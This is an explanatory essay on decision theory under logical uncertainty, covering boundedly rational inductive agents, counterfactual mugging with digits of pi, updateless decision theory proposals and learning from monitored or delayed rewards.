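### Learning to bet on digits

In the main example, round t offers a choice between the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a guaranteed reward of x_t. The digit in the original bet lies between the digits offered in rounds 332 and 333. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent should take the digit only when x_t is below 1/2, and each part of the definition brings it closer to doing so.

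The ban on overestimating doesn't specify which option to take. For example, an agent could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. Its average estimate would be 0.5, which is also its average reward.

Suppose the agent must also cover the strategy "take x_t and promise x_t". This strategy always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x_t. Since the agent cannot overestimate its reward on average, its average reward must in the long run be at least the average of x_t. Always taking the certain amount would satisfy this requirement, even if x_t were only 0.1.

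The agent must also cover the strategy "take the digit and promise 1/2 − ε" for every small positive ε. Suppose ε is 0.01. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its choice of test rounds is unrelated to which digits are 1s, so the strategy earns about 0.5 per test, which is 0.01 more than it promised. After a million tests, the strategy's record should be about +10,000. A record that keeps rising cannot go to minus infinity, so the agent can reject this strategy only finitely many times, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. Repeating the argument with smaller values of ε brings the lower limit arbitrarily close to 0.5.

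The ε is necessary. If the strategy's promised reward were exactly 1/2, its record would behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which eventually fall below any given level. The agent could wait for the record to reach a new low each time before rejecting the strategy.

Together, these conditions require the agent's estimate to be at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t in the long run, and its average reward to match its average estimate. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always taking the certain amount earns 0.45 on average, and always taking the digit earns 0.5. A BRIA must average 0.55. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when x_t is 0.3 and the certain amount when x_t is 0.6, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

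### Building the agent with an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by describing an algorithm. It numbers the strategies and gives each one a starting wealth of 0. In each round, every strategy bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

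Every strategy also receives a small allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, for example, giving strategy i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each strategy's allowances then add up to infinity over time, but the total across all strategies in round n is only about 1.64/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose that a round offers a choice between a digit of pi and a guaranteed 0.6. The cautious strategy takes the guaranteed amount and promises 0.6, the modest strategy takes the digit and promises 0.49, and the boastful strategy takes the digit and promises 1. The cautious and modest strategies each have a wealth of 5 and bid what they promise, but the boastful strategy has only 0.2, so it bids 0.2. The cautious strategy wins, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. If the next round offers a guaranteed 0.3 instead, the cautious strategy bids only 0.3, and the modest strategy wins with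 0.49 and gains 0.01 on average.

The boastful strategy must wait until its allowances raise its wealth above the other bids. It then stakes all its wealth on a digit. If the digit is 1, its wealth rises to 1 and it wins the next round too, with a bid of 1. The first 0 leaves it with almost nothing, and it must wait for its allowances to build up again.

This algorithm meets both conditions. The agent's estimate in each round is the bid that the winner pays, so the agent's total overestimate equals the strategies' total losses. A strategy cannot bid more than its wealth, so the strategies can never lose more than their allowances. By round 1,000, the allowances add up to about 12.3, so the agent has overestimated by at most about 0.012 per round on average. By round one million, the limit is about 0.00002.

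If the agent rejects a strategy, the strategy's promise was higher than the winning bid. The strategy would have won if it could have bid its full promise, so its wealth must be less than its promise, which is at most 1. If the agent rejects a strategy infinitely often, the strategy has less than 1 left at each rejection, even though its total allowance grows without limit. It can only have lost the rest in rounds that it won. Those rounds are its tests, so its record goes to minus infinity, as the definition requires.

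The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the strategies it considers. If every strategy uses at most some multiple of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q(t) must grow without limit but can grow extremely slowly. The agent runs only a few strategies at first and adds the others over time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a BRIA needs this extra time. If it ran as fast as its strategies, one of them could calculate what the agent was about to do. Whenever the agent had at least two options and an estimate below 1, this strategy could promise 1 and recommend an option the agent was not going to take. The agent would keep rejecting the strategy without ever testing it.

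### What the agent can expect to earn

The main theorems are about average rewards in the long run. Suppose an efficient program can pick out an option in each round and calculate a minimum reward L_t that the option is certain to pay. A BRIA's average reward will then be at least the average of L_t. The proof uses the strategy that takes this option and promises L_t. The reward is always at least L_t, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least L_t too. Since the agent cannot overestimate its rewards on average, the result follows. Nobody can therefore keep extracting money from a BRIA by offering it bad deals, as long as it can easily see that it could decline.

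Another theorem covers options whose payoffs depend on facts like the digits of pi. It applies when an efficient program can calculate an amount μ_t in each round and the option's payoffs are pseudorandom with means μ_t. Pseudorandom here means that if a program with the agent's computing power picks out infinitely many rounds in advance, the average payoff in those rounds approaches the average of μ_t. Under these conditions, a BRIA will earn at least the average of μ_t. For binary digits of pi, μ_t would be 1/2 if the digits are pseudorandom. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for truly random options, such as lottery tickets.

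The digits must be unpredictable to the agent as well as to the strategies. An agent that could predict them might test the strategy "take the digit" only when the digit was 0. The strategy would then fail every test, giving the agent grounds to reject it. The definition also accounts for information in the options themselves, such as an attached note that gives a digit of pi.

### Bets on the agent's own choice

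Oesterheld and colleagues use the *Simplified Adversarial Offer* to show that logical omniscience can lead to a contradiction, not just impractical advice. Option a_0 pays 1/2. Option a_1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a_0 in this problem, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a logically omniscient agent always takes the best option and never randomizes. It therefore knows the output of its own program. If the output is a_0, then a_1 is worth 1 and the agent should take a_1. If the output is a_1, then a_1 is worth 0 and the agent should take a_0. Either way, it chooses something other than what it knew it would choose, so no such agent can exist.

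A BRIA that faces this offer repeatedly learns to take a_0. The strategy "take a_0 and promise 1/2" always yields the reward it promises, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average. Taking a_1 always yields 0, so the agent has to take a_0 in almost every round. The strategy "take a_1 and promise 1" yields 1 less than it promises in every test. In the rounds when the agent took a_0, a_1 would have yielded 1, but the agent can't get that reward in any test.

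A critic could object that this agent always has *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned by following another strategy. Researchers who study repeated choice often require average regret to shrink to zero. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that always takes a_0 earns 0.5 a round, while a_1 would have given 1, so its average regret is 0.5.

An agent could reduce its regret by earning less. If it takes a_0 in half of the rounds, on a fixed schedule, it earns 0.25 on average. With the same payments, always taking a_0 would have earned 0.5, and so would always taking a_1. The agent's average regret is therefore 0.25, the lowest possible for a fixed schedule compared with these two strategies. Regret can shrink to zero if the agent chooses at random in a way that the offer cannot depend on. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial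 agents can nearly always do this in practice, but do not think a theory of rational choice should depend on it.

They also give an example in which an agent that can randomise still does badly by minimising regret. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option a_1. Option a_1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option a_2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes a_1 gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because a_2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes a_2 gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because a_1 would have paid the same. The example is a strong reply for problems in which the reward depends on a prediction of the agent. It gives no reason to tolerate regret in ordinary bets, where an option's payoff does not depend on how likely the agent was to choose it.

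In Newcomb's problem, BRIAs learn to take only the closed box. If the predictor is always right, taking only the closed box is certain to pay the large sum, so the theorem on guaranteed payoffs applies. The theorem would also apply to Garrabrant's second reward if P(A = 5) came from a perfect predictor, because taking the 5 would then always give a reward of 0.105 and taking the 10 would always give 0.01.

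The theorem doesn't cover Garrabrant's original version, in which the predictor may be unable to foresee a test. An agent that usually takes the 10 may get only about 0.006 if it unexpectedly tests taking the 5. A strategy that promised 0.105 for taking the 5 would fail such a test, and the agent could go on taking the 10. Replacing random exploration with an auction therefore helps only if the predictor can foresee tests as well as it foresees other choices.

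*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a different kind of agent on Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the experiment, the closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. If the agent does so with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the probability of this prediction is

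p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor predicts one box with probability p, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 does so half the time whatever the agent does. If the other box contained $1, for example, taking only the closed box would be better whenever the accuracy α was above 0.55. The agent consistently found the best policy at each level of accuracy. Its advantage was a world model designed for problems in which the prediction depends on the policy. A BRIA doesn't need such a model, but it has to learn everything from its tests.

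BRIAs can also learn to cooperate with each other. In a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Oesterheld and colleagues construct pairs of BRIAs that cooperate in most rounds and estimate a reward such as 0.5. When one of them tests defection, the other defects in the same round, so strategies that predict more than 0.5 for defecting earn only 0.3 and fail. But the same theorem also allows pairs that defect almost all the time. The theory guarantees each player only the 0.3 that it can secure by defecting.

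### Long runs, missing rewards and plans

These guarantees, like those of logical induction, don't apply to any particular round. An agent that makes absurd choices in the first trillion rounds can still be a BRIA, so the theory cannot determine whether to take a single bet on the 10^100th digit.

The auction can also take a very long time to find a good strategy. Suppose the winning bids are around 0.5 and the best strategy is number 1,000 on the list. With an allowance of 1/(n × i²), that strategy's wealth would take about 10^217,000 rounds to reach 0.5. Dividing by the square root of n instead of by n would reduce the wait to about 63 billion rounds. But it would also increase the allowances in the early rounds, raising the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to 0.10. A designer could also put promising strategies near the top of the list, but would need to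 know which ones they were.

The agent must also observe its reward after every round, because the auction credits that reward to the winner. In the example with pi, someone must therefore calculate the 2^t-th digit before the next bet. The record computation of pi covers only the first 49 rounds. A BRIA could learn from the early digits, but the theorems assume that rewards keep arriving forever.

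Finally, a BRIA treats each round as if it were the only one. Suppose that option B always pays 0.1 more than option A, but that taking B reduces the rewards of both options in the next round by 0.4. If A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.6 before any reduction, an agent that always takes A earns 0.5 a round, while one that always takes B earns 0.6 in the first round and 0.2 in every round after that. A BRIA still learns to take B, because B pays more than A in every round.

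An auction for long-term plans would need different rules. Suppose strategies could buy the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward at the end. A plan that starts on day 1 pays 0.9 or 0.3 on day 3, depending on a coin toss on day 2, so it is worth 0.6. If the owner has to sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, a rival can wait for the toss and buy the plan only when it is going to pay 0.9. An owner that paid 0.6 then gets back 0.6 or 0.3, losing 0.15 on average. Bidding less also lowers the price the rival has to beat, so the owner breaks even only if it bids no more than 0.3. The agent might therefore choose a guaranteed 0.4 over a plan worth 0.6. If owners could instead refuse to sell, a strategy that becomes rich early could hold on to long plans and use the income to keep better strategies out.

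## Judging a choice before or after the fact is known

The value of a long plan can change while an agent carries it out, for example after a coin toss or a calculation. A bet on a digit of pi may look excellent until the agent calculates the digit and finds that the bet is certain to lose.

An agent normally does better by using its newest estimate, which takes more into account. But this can make it do worse if its reward also depends on what it would have done had the fact been different. Some researchers therefore want agents to be *updateless*, which means choosing the policy that looked best before they learned a fact and keeping to it afterwards. An *updateful* agent chooses based on what it knows at the time.

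The difference between judging a choice before and after the fact is known never matters for the 10^100th digit of pi, because nobody is going to learn that digit. The problem arises with digits like the millionth, which an ordinary computer can find in about a second.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, an honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the agent has seen tails, paying only loses it $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

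In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay in the even case. Nesov thought the two versions were essentially the same, and he wanted to overturn the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth could not have been different.

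The digit makes it harder for Omega to work out whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. The digit is the 10,001st, which is 5. Suppose the agent's program is "work out the digit, and pay if it is odd". If Omega simply runs this program, the program finds an odd digit and pays, although its instructions are to refuse if the digit is even. Nesov's solution is for Omega to edit the program first, replacing the part that works out whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", and then run the rest. The edited program does not pay, so the agent does not get the $10,000.

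### The argument for paying

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev uses the millionth digit of pi and connects Omega's offer to an ordinary bet, which wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, it is worth −$100. Slepnev's argument for paying even then has six steps:

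1. A good method of choosing always does what the agent would have committed itself to do in advance.
2. An agent can commit itself by writing a successor, a program that will face the choice in its place.
3. Suppose the agent cannot work out the digit before it writes the successor, but the successor will be able to. The agent receives whatever the successor wins or loses.
4. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so the agent has one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays when asked.
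5. A successor that pays will win $10,000 if the digit is odd and lose $100 if it is even. Writing such a successor therefore amounts to accepting the bet.
6. An agent that gives the two cases equal probability accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays. By the first step, the agent should also pay if it faces Omega itself, even if it has already calculated the digit.

An agent is unstable if it refuses to pay once it knows the digit, because before learning the digit it would rewrite itself, if it could, as an agent that pays. Slepnev found this conclusion startling because the rewritten agent might find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, yet it would give up money for the sake of a case that makes no more sense than 2 + 2 = 5.

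Whether an agent should act on what it calculates depends on the problem. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), an agent should pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offers it the bet directly. In the direct bet, the agent can calculate first and then accept only if the digit is odd. This is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than accepting without calculating. In the mugging, the same behaviour earns nothing, because Omega gives money only to agents that would pay in the even case.

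A reader of Slepnev's post asked for a proof that keeping to earlier commitments is always best. No proof can cover every situation, because an environment could punish agents for making commitments. Slepnev's argument therefore depends on the weaker claim that commitment is beneficial in problems without such punishments. That claim seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion could prove it.

Another objection is that an agent learns something different from a calculation than from a coin toss. An agent that sees tails can think of heads and tails as two possible worlds. It has only learned which one it is in, and may still care about the other. An agent that finds an even digit learns that the world with an odd digit was never possible, so there is no one there to help. This is some reason not to care about the odd case after the calculation. But an agent that has to choose a successor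 before it can do the calculation cannot tell which case is impossible.

### What would follow if the digit were different

Omega's offer assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do if the digit were different. In the discussion of Nesov's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether the agent should still pay if the puzzle used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi, so that Omega had to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov thought the same kind of editing could in principle handle this, but would be much harder because so much of what the agent knows depends on 0 being even.

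Dai concluded that such questions have no objective answer, even for the digit of pi, and that the result depends on how Omega's program works. An agent that knew that program could change its own code to make Omega pay. Another Omega might reward a different change, so no single way of choosing would be stable against every Omega.

The problem has a clear answer if the agent has no time to check the digit, because Omega can run the agent's program with the message "the digit is even" and see what it does. But an agent that has time to check may discover that the message is false. In a 2023 draft quoted in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Martín Soto explains that Omega would then have to falsify the agent's check too, and that there is no principled way to identify which part of a program's work counts as calculating the digit.

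Readers of Slepnev's post considered having Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because a false condition makes any "if" statement true. Omega could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. If an agent's code plainly tells it to pay when asked, the first statement can be proved from the code alone, while proving the second requires calculating the digit. This works well when the digit is hard to calculate. If there were a very short proof that the digit was odd, both statements would have short proofs, and the agent could miss the $10,000 for reasons unrelated to its policy. One reply was that an agent would probably know such an easy digit before making any commitment, and would then have no reason to commit to paying.

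Dai also suggested that the agent could pay without taking impossible worlds seriously. When its calculation shows an even digit, the agent may be the real one or the edited copy that Omega is running. If it is the copy, paying loses no real money and earns the real agent $10,000. The agent only has to doubt its own calculation, not arithmetic. This is an attractive reason to pay, but it relies on Omega running an edited copy and on the agent being unable to detect the edit.

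*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, gives an example in which an agent's reward depends on which calculations Omega edits. Suppose the digit is 1, Omega rewards agents that would pay if it were 0, and two logical inductors both know the digit. The most influential traders in inductor A calculate it in a disguised way that Omega overlooks. When Omega imagines a world where the digit is 0, A still believes it is 1, realises the situation is not real and pays. Omega finds and alters the corresponding traders in inductor B, so B believes there that the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A but not B because of how they calculate the digit, although both had reached the same belief about it. Diffractor considers this an unfair problem.

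The way Omega builds the imaginary case also affects how much the agent should learn before it chooses a policy. In an example of Diffractor's, Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches the main one 75% of the time. If both values of the second bit are equally likely, an agent that always pays expects

½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50.

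An agent that pays only when the second bit is 1 expects

½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

The agent should therefore look, as long as Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines a different main bit. If Omega might change both, the agent may do better to choose its policy without looking. Diffractor concludes that an agent should learn everything that Omega holds fixed before choosing a policy. For a digit of pi, that could mean learning a lot of mathematics, but which parts depends on what Omega holds fixed.

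### Garrabrant's second obstacle

A logical inductor has trouble with these problems even if the predictor's method is completely clear. The first obstacle Garrabrant described was that an agent cannot learn from options it never takes, and the second is that the agent cannot set aside what it has calculated.

In his example, the agent takes either $5 or $10 after learning a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor has far more computing power than the agent but learns b much later. It also knows exactly what the agent would do for either value of b. If A is the amount the agent takes, its reward is

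U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000,

where Q(A = 5 | b = 0) is the probability the predictor gives to the agent taking the 5 if b is 0. When b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. When b is 0, there is no bonus. If the predictor is accurate, three possible policies have these rewards:

| Policy | Reward when b = 0 | Reward when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
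| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 when b = 0 and the 10 when b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

Garrabrant's agent learns to take the 10 almost always, although this is the worst of the three. When b is 0, the agent will not get the bonus, so taking the 10 earns it an extra 0.005. When b is 1, its choice doesn't affect the prediction of what it would have done if b were 0, so taking the 10 again earns it an extra 0.005. The agent loses most of the reward through these choices, even though each one is right given what it knows.

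Garrabrant's everyday example is keeping secrets. Someone who sometimes has a secret may want to decline certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, because refusing only when they have a secret would reveal it. Poker players have a similar reason to bet the same way with strong and weak hands. The secret-keeper and the poker player may each have to accept a slightly worse result in one case to get a better one in the other.

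An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve Garrabrant's problem by going back to its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it learned b. Its current beliefs are its prior adjusted for what it has observed, so it can undo the adjustment and compare the averages in the table. A logical inductor's earlier prices come from a less informed market and may be completely wrong, so going back to them is not the same as removing one fact from its current beliefs.

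Garrabrant tried to give the agent a usable prior with *universal inductors*. *Universal Inductors* defines these as sequences of computable probability distributions over infinite bit strings that also form a logical inductor that is given no proofs. An agent could start with such a distribution, adjust it as it learned about arithmetic, and return to the original when it needed to be updateless.

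Garrabrant reports in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* (2017) that this failed for the digits of pi. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a program that prints many of them and then switches to different digits usually has to be longer. A powerful universal inductor gives more probability to strings with short programs, so after seeing the early digits it is confident about the later ones. It can be unsure which mathematical axioms apply, but not what a particular calculation will produce. An agent that goes back to this prior therefore still knows the digit it was supposed to set aside.

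### Two agents and one universe

The problem that prompted Slepnev's argument has much higher stakes. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai imagines one agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as many staples as possible. Omega gives one of them control of the universe, depending on the millionth digit of pi, and makes the universe better suited to what the other agent wants.

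| | Digit is odd, paperclip agent in control | Digit is even, staple agent in control |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| Each hands over control | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

Before either agent knows the digit, the paperclip agent values keeping control at 5 × 10^9 paperclips and a deal to hand over control at 5 × 10^19. The staple agent would gain just as much from the deal. Omega then announces that the digit is odd, and the paperclip agent checks the calculation. The staple agent asks for control, since both of them would have agreed to this beforehand. If the paperclip agent accepts, it gets no paperclips instead of 10^10.

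One participant first argued that the paperclip agent should refuse, because both agents know the digit and the even case is impossible, but later noticed that this reasoning makes knowing the digit harmful. Whichever way the digit turns out, learning it removes the losing agent's prospect of 10^20 paperclips or staples, and the winner gets only 10^10. By the end, the participant no longer knew which decision was right.

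The answer may depend on how Omega picked the digit. If it chose a position in pi at random, the deal is much like one based on a coin flip, and a commenter thought the agents should cooperate. But if Omega searched for a position with an odd digit, an even digit might never have been a real possibility. Counterfactual mugging has the same weakness, since an Omega that picks only even digits could keep taking money from agents that pay.

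Dai applies the problem to two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give each person's goals, but those weights will probably look wrong once the AI has worked out how well it can satisfy each of them. Or they could let the AI calculate the weights later, using a formal rule for dividing the gains. The AI might then discover facts that leave one of them with nothing to bargain with, and that person would have preferred to settle earlier.

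If the staple agent is right, it is hard to say how far its reasoning should go. Dai asks what deal the agents would have made if they did not know that the first digit of pi was odd, or even that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Learning without breaking every promise

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses a repeated bet to show how much money an agent can lose by following updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai developed. Omega returns every week, uses the same digit of pi each time, and asks for another $100. If the digit had gone the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 every week. Because the weekly amounts add up, an updateless agent that pays once should keep paying forever. Demski suspects that after a hundred weeks many people would feel foolish for giving up so much money to help a world that does not exist.

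Learning agents need a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange possibilities. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards that richly reward agents for being updateful on Earth. An updateless agent with this prior might refuse Omega's offers on Earth because the lizards would reward it for refusing, even after it finds that it does not live in their world.

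Demski considers a rule called *Eventual Learning*. The agent stays updateless about recent facts but gradually updates on older ones, so that it eventually takes every fact into account. It can pay Omega in the first few weeks and stop later. Demski does not insist that the rule is correct. The obvious objection is that it makes the agent unstable again, because an earlier version would want to prevent the later one from updating. Demski replied in 2024 that no known theorem showed that updateless agents would keep their own design either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

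Another possibility is to treat the choice as a bargain between the two cases. In Demski's example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega asks for $100 up to five times. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases. If it never pays, the product is 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, and paying three times gives 30,500 × 200 = 6,100,000. The agent therefore pays twice, whereas an agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times.

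Demski developed the bargaining idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The method divides the prior into hypotheses and works out how well an updateful agent would do under each. It then looks for a policy that does better under every hypothesis, and maximises the product of the gains. Suppose Omega makes two offers on the same digit, one that pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and costs $100 if it is even, and another with the cases reversed. An updateful agent knows the digit by the time Omega asks for money, so it refuses to pay and gets nothing from either offer. An agent that would pay on either offer gains $9,900 whether the digit is odd or even, so it does better under both hypotheses.

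With a single offer, agreeing loses $100 in the even case and brings nothing back, so there is no reason to agree in that case, and the method does not give Slepnev's answer to the original problem. Demski also points out that the method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the best available product is zero even if all the other hypotheses could benefit.

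In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024), Diffractor proposes that when a choice matters because of what would happen in another case, the agent should use the beliefs of its latest past self that did not yet know which case was real. For the millionth digit of pi, this is the agent just before it finished calculating the digit. An even earlier self would usually have preferred to wait and commit with more knowledge. The agent cannot use the beliefs of a self in the other case, because there is no objective fact about what it would believe if the digits of pi were different.

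Under this proposal, an agent can break its promise if keeping it turns out to be far worse than its past self expected. This would help in some of the harder cases, but Diffractor had not yet managed to fit a logical inductor into the theory. The proposal assumes that the past self had sensible beliefs about how its choices in one case affect the other.

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who writes as SMK worry about agents that commit themselves too early. Two rivals may each want to commit to an aggressive policy before the other does, so neither can spend long thinking first. They propose that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it should revise its prior and use the new prior to reconsider its commitment. This does not apply to an agent that gives even chances to two answers about a digit of pi, because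 the agent has already considered both answers and only lacks the calculation that would show which is true.

A review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* recommends that an agent keep using its prior about the physical world but learn about logic from experience. The agent would then pay Omega when a coin had landed tails, but would eventually stop paying when the bet was on a digit it knew to be even. The reviewer expects this to follow from a formal theory but has not proved it. The approach avoids impossible worlds, but it means accepting that an agent might want to rewrite itself before it does a calculation.

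### Whose mathematical knowledge counts

A designer who wants an agent to maximise its expected reward must also decide which state of mathematical knowledge to use when calculating that expectation. In Slepnev's problem, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 if the designer has not calculated the digit, but −$100 if the designer knows that the digit is even.

One suggestion in the discussion of Dai's problem was to use what the programmers knew when they wrote the agent as its starting point. If they knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the agent would treat only the millionth as uncertain. This fits the argument about writing a successor, since the programmers write the agent. But if the agent used that starting point for every choice, it would also keep acting on whatever the programmers had misunderstood. A later starting point corrects more of their mistakes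 but rules out more of the deals they would have wanted the agent to keep.

The programmers may not be able to describe their own beliefs accurately enough to use them as a starting point. Demski imagines that they have narrowed these beliefs down to two possible priors and that a superintelligent AI could find out which is right. If the AI always gave both priors equal weight, its choices might be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The programmers would want the AI to act on what it found out, so even a designer who favours updatelessness needs to let it update on at least this question.

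## Learning when the reward is seldom or never seen

To learn from experience, an agent has to find out what its choices earned. A boundedly rational inductive agent sees its reward after every round, so if it bets repeatedly on digits of pi, someone has to calculate each digit before the next bet. When the digits are too far into pi to calculate in time, payments arrive late or not at all, and the agent has to judge new bets by the payments it has already seen.

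### Two rules with the same record

Suppose that under one rule, the reward in round n is the nth binary digit of pi. Under a second rule, the rewards are the same up to the last digit anyone has computed, and are the opposite digit after that (1 for a 0, and 0 for a 1). The record is about 10^15 binary digits. Even if the agent had received the reward for every one of them, all those rewards would fit both rules.

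An agent that cannot predict the binary digits of pi has no reason to care which rule is right. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a bet on it is worth 0.5 under either rule, and a guaranteed 0.6 is better. The rules matter once the agent can compute a digit before the bet pays out. If the digit is 1, the bet is worth 1 under the first rule and nothing under the second. The agent cannot learn how the payer will behave by computing more digits.

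If the switch came at a fixed place, one more payment would decide between these two rules, but a rule that switches one digit later would then fit the payments just as well. If the switch instead moves with the record, no payment can ever reveal it, because the payer has to compute a digit before paying for it. The two rules then give the same rewards forever, though they could still be different utility functions.

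The natural response is to prefer simpler rules. Suppose the agent first gives the plain rule a probability of ½. It divides the other ½ among rules that switch after digit n, giving each a share of 1/(n(n + 1)) of that half. These shares add up to 1. After N payments that fit the plain rule, only switches after digit N or later are still possible, and their shares add up to 1/N. The probability that the rule will ever switch is then 1/(N + 1), or about one in 10^15 for the present record.

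An agent has good reason to act on the shortest rule that fits the payments it has seen if the people who write payment rules tend to write short ones. Always doing so also limits its mistakes, as long as payments keep coming. Each wrong prediction about a payment eliminates at least one rule, so the agent can't make more mistakes than there are rules shorter than the true one.

But the figure of one in 10^15 depends on the agent's initial probabilities. If the agent had based them on the length of each rule's shortest description, it would have given more weight to a switch after digit 10^100, which takes a few symbols to write, than to one at an arbitrary place near 10^15. No reward for an earlier digit could reduce that weight relative to the plain rule. Description length also depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies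 to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" needs the longer definition.

Preferring simpler rules also does little to exclude a rival such as "the payer pays whatever their computer prints". That rule is about as short as the rule that payment depends on the mathematical fact itself, and it fits the same record unless the computer has made a mistake.

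Some machine learning researchers consider every reward function that fits what the agent has seen, without preferring simple rules. They study *monitored Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and a separate monitor determines whether it sees each reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem solvable if one policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. The problem is "hopeless" if every policy is best under at least one of those functions. Betting on digits beyond the record is hopeless if the agent never sees another payment, because for any series of bets, some reward function fits the past and favours that series.

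According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent that can never observe even one of its rewards has no guarantee of finding the best policy. The paper's fallback is the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. An agent using this fallback would value a bet on a distant digit at 0 and take a guaranteed 0.01 instead. It would be safe from a hidden switch, but it would give up a bet that is probably worth 0.5.

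### Answers that arrive late

Delayed rewards cause a different problem, since the agent may have to make many predictions before it can check any of them. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows how such delays can make a good forecaster look worse than a reckless one. In its example, the forecasters predict the first coin toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, always before seeing the result. The penalty for each prediction is its squared error.

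A forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses 0.25 on each prediction. A gambler that always gives heads a probability of 1 loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails. Suppose the first six coins land tails and the seventh lands heads. The gambler has been wrong 111,111 times and then right a million times, so its total loss is 111,111. The forecaster's total loss is about 277,778. If the eighth coin lands tails, the gambler's total loss is again much larger than the forecaster's.

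A second gambler could always predict tails. To do as well as both gamblers, a forecaster would have to favor the correct side on every coin flip, which nobody can do with fair coins. Therefore, no method can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. Giving less weight to later predictions would solve the problem in this example, but the same weights would fail if the blocks grew faster.

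Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each prediction comes after the answer to the previous one, so a gambler gets only one bet per coin. Their algorithm approaches the best possible predictions on any part of the sequence where one of its forecasters already makes them and every answer eventually arrives, though convergence may take an extremely long time.

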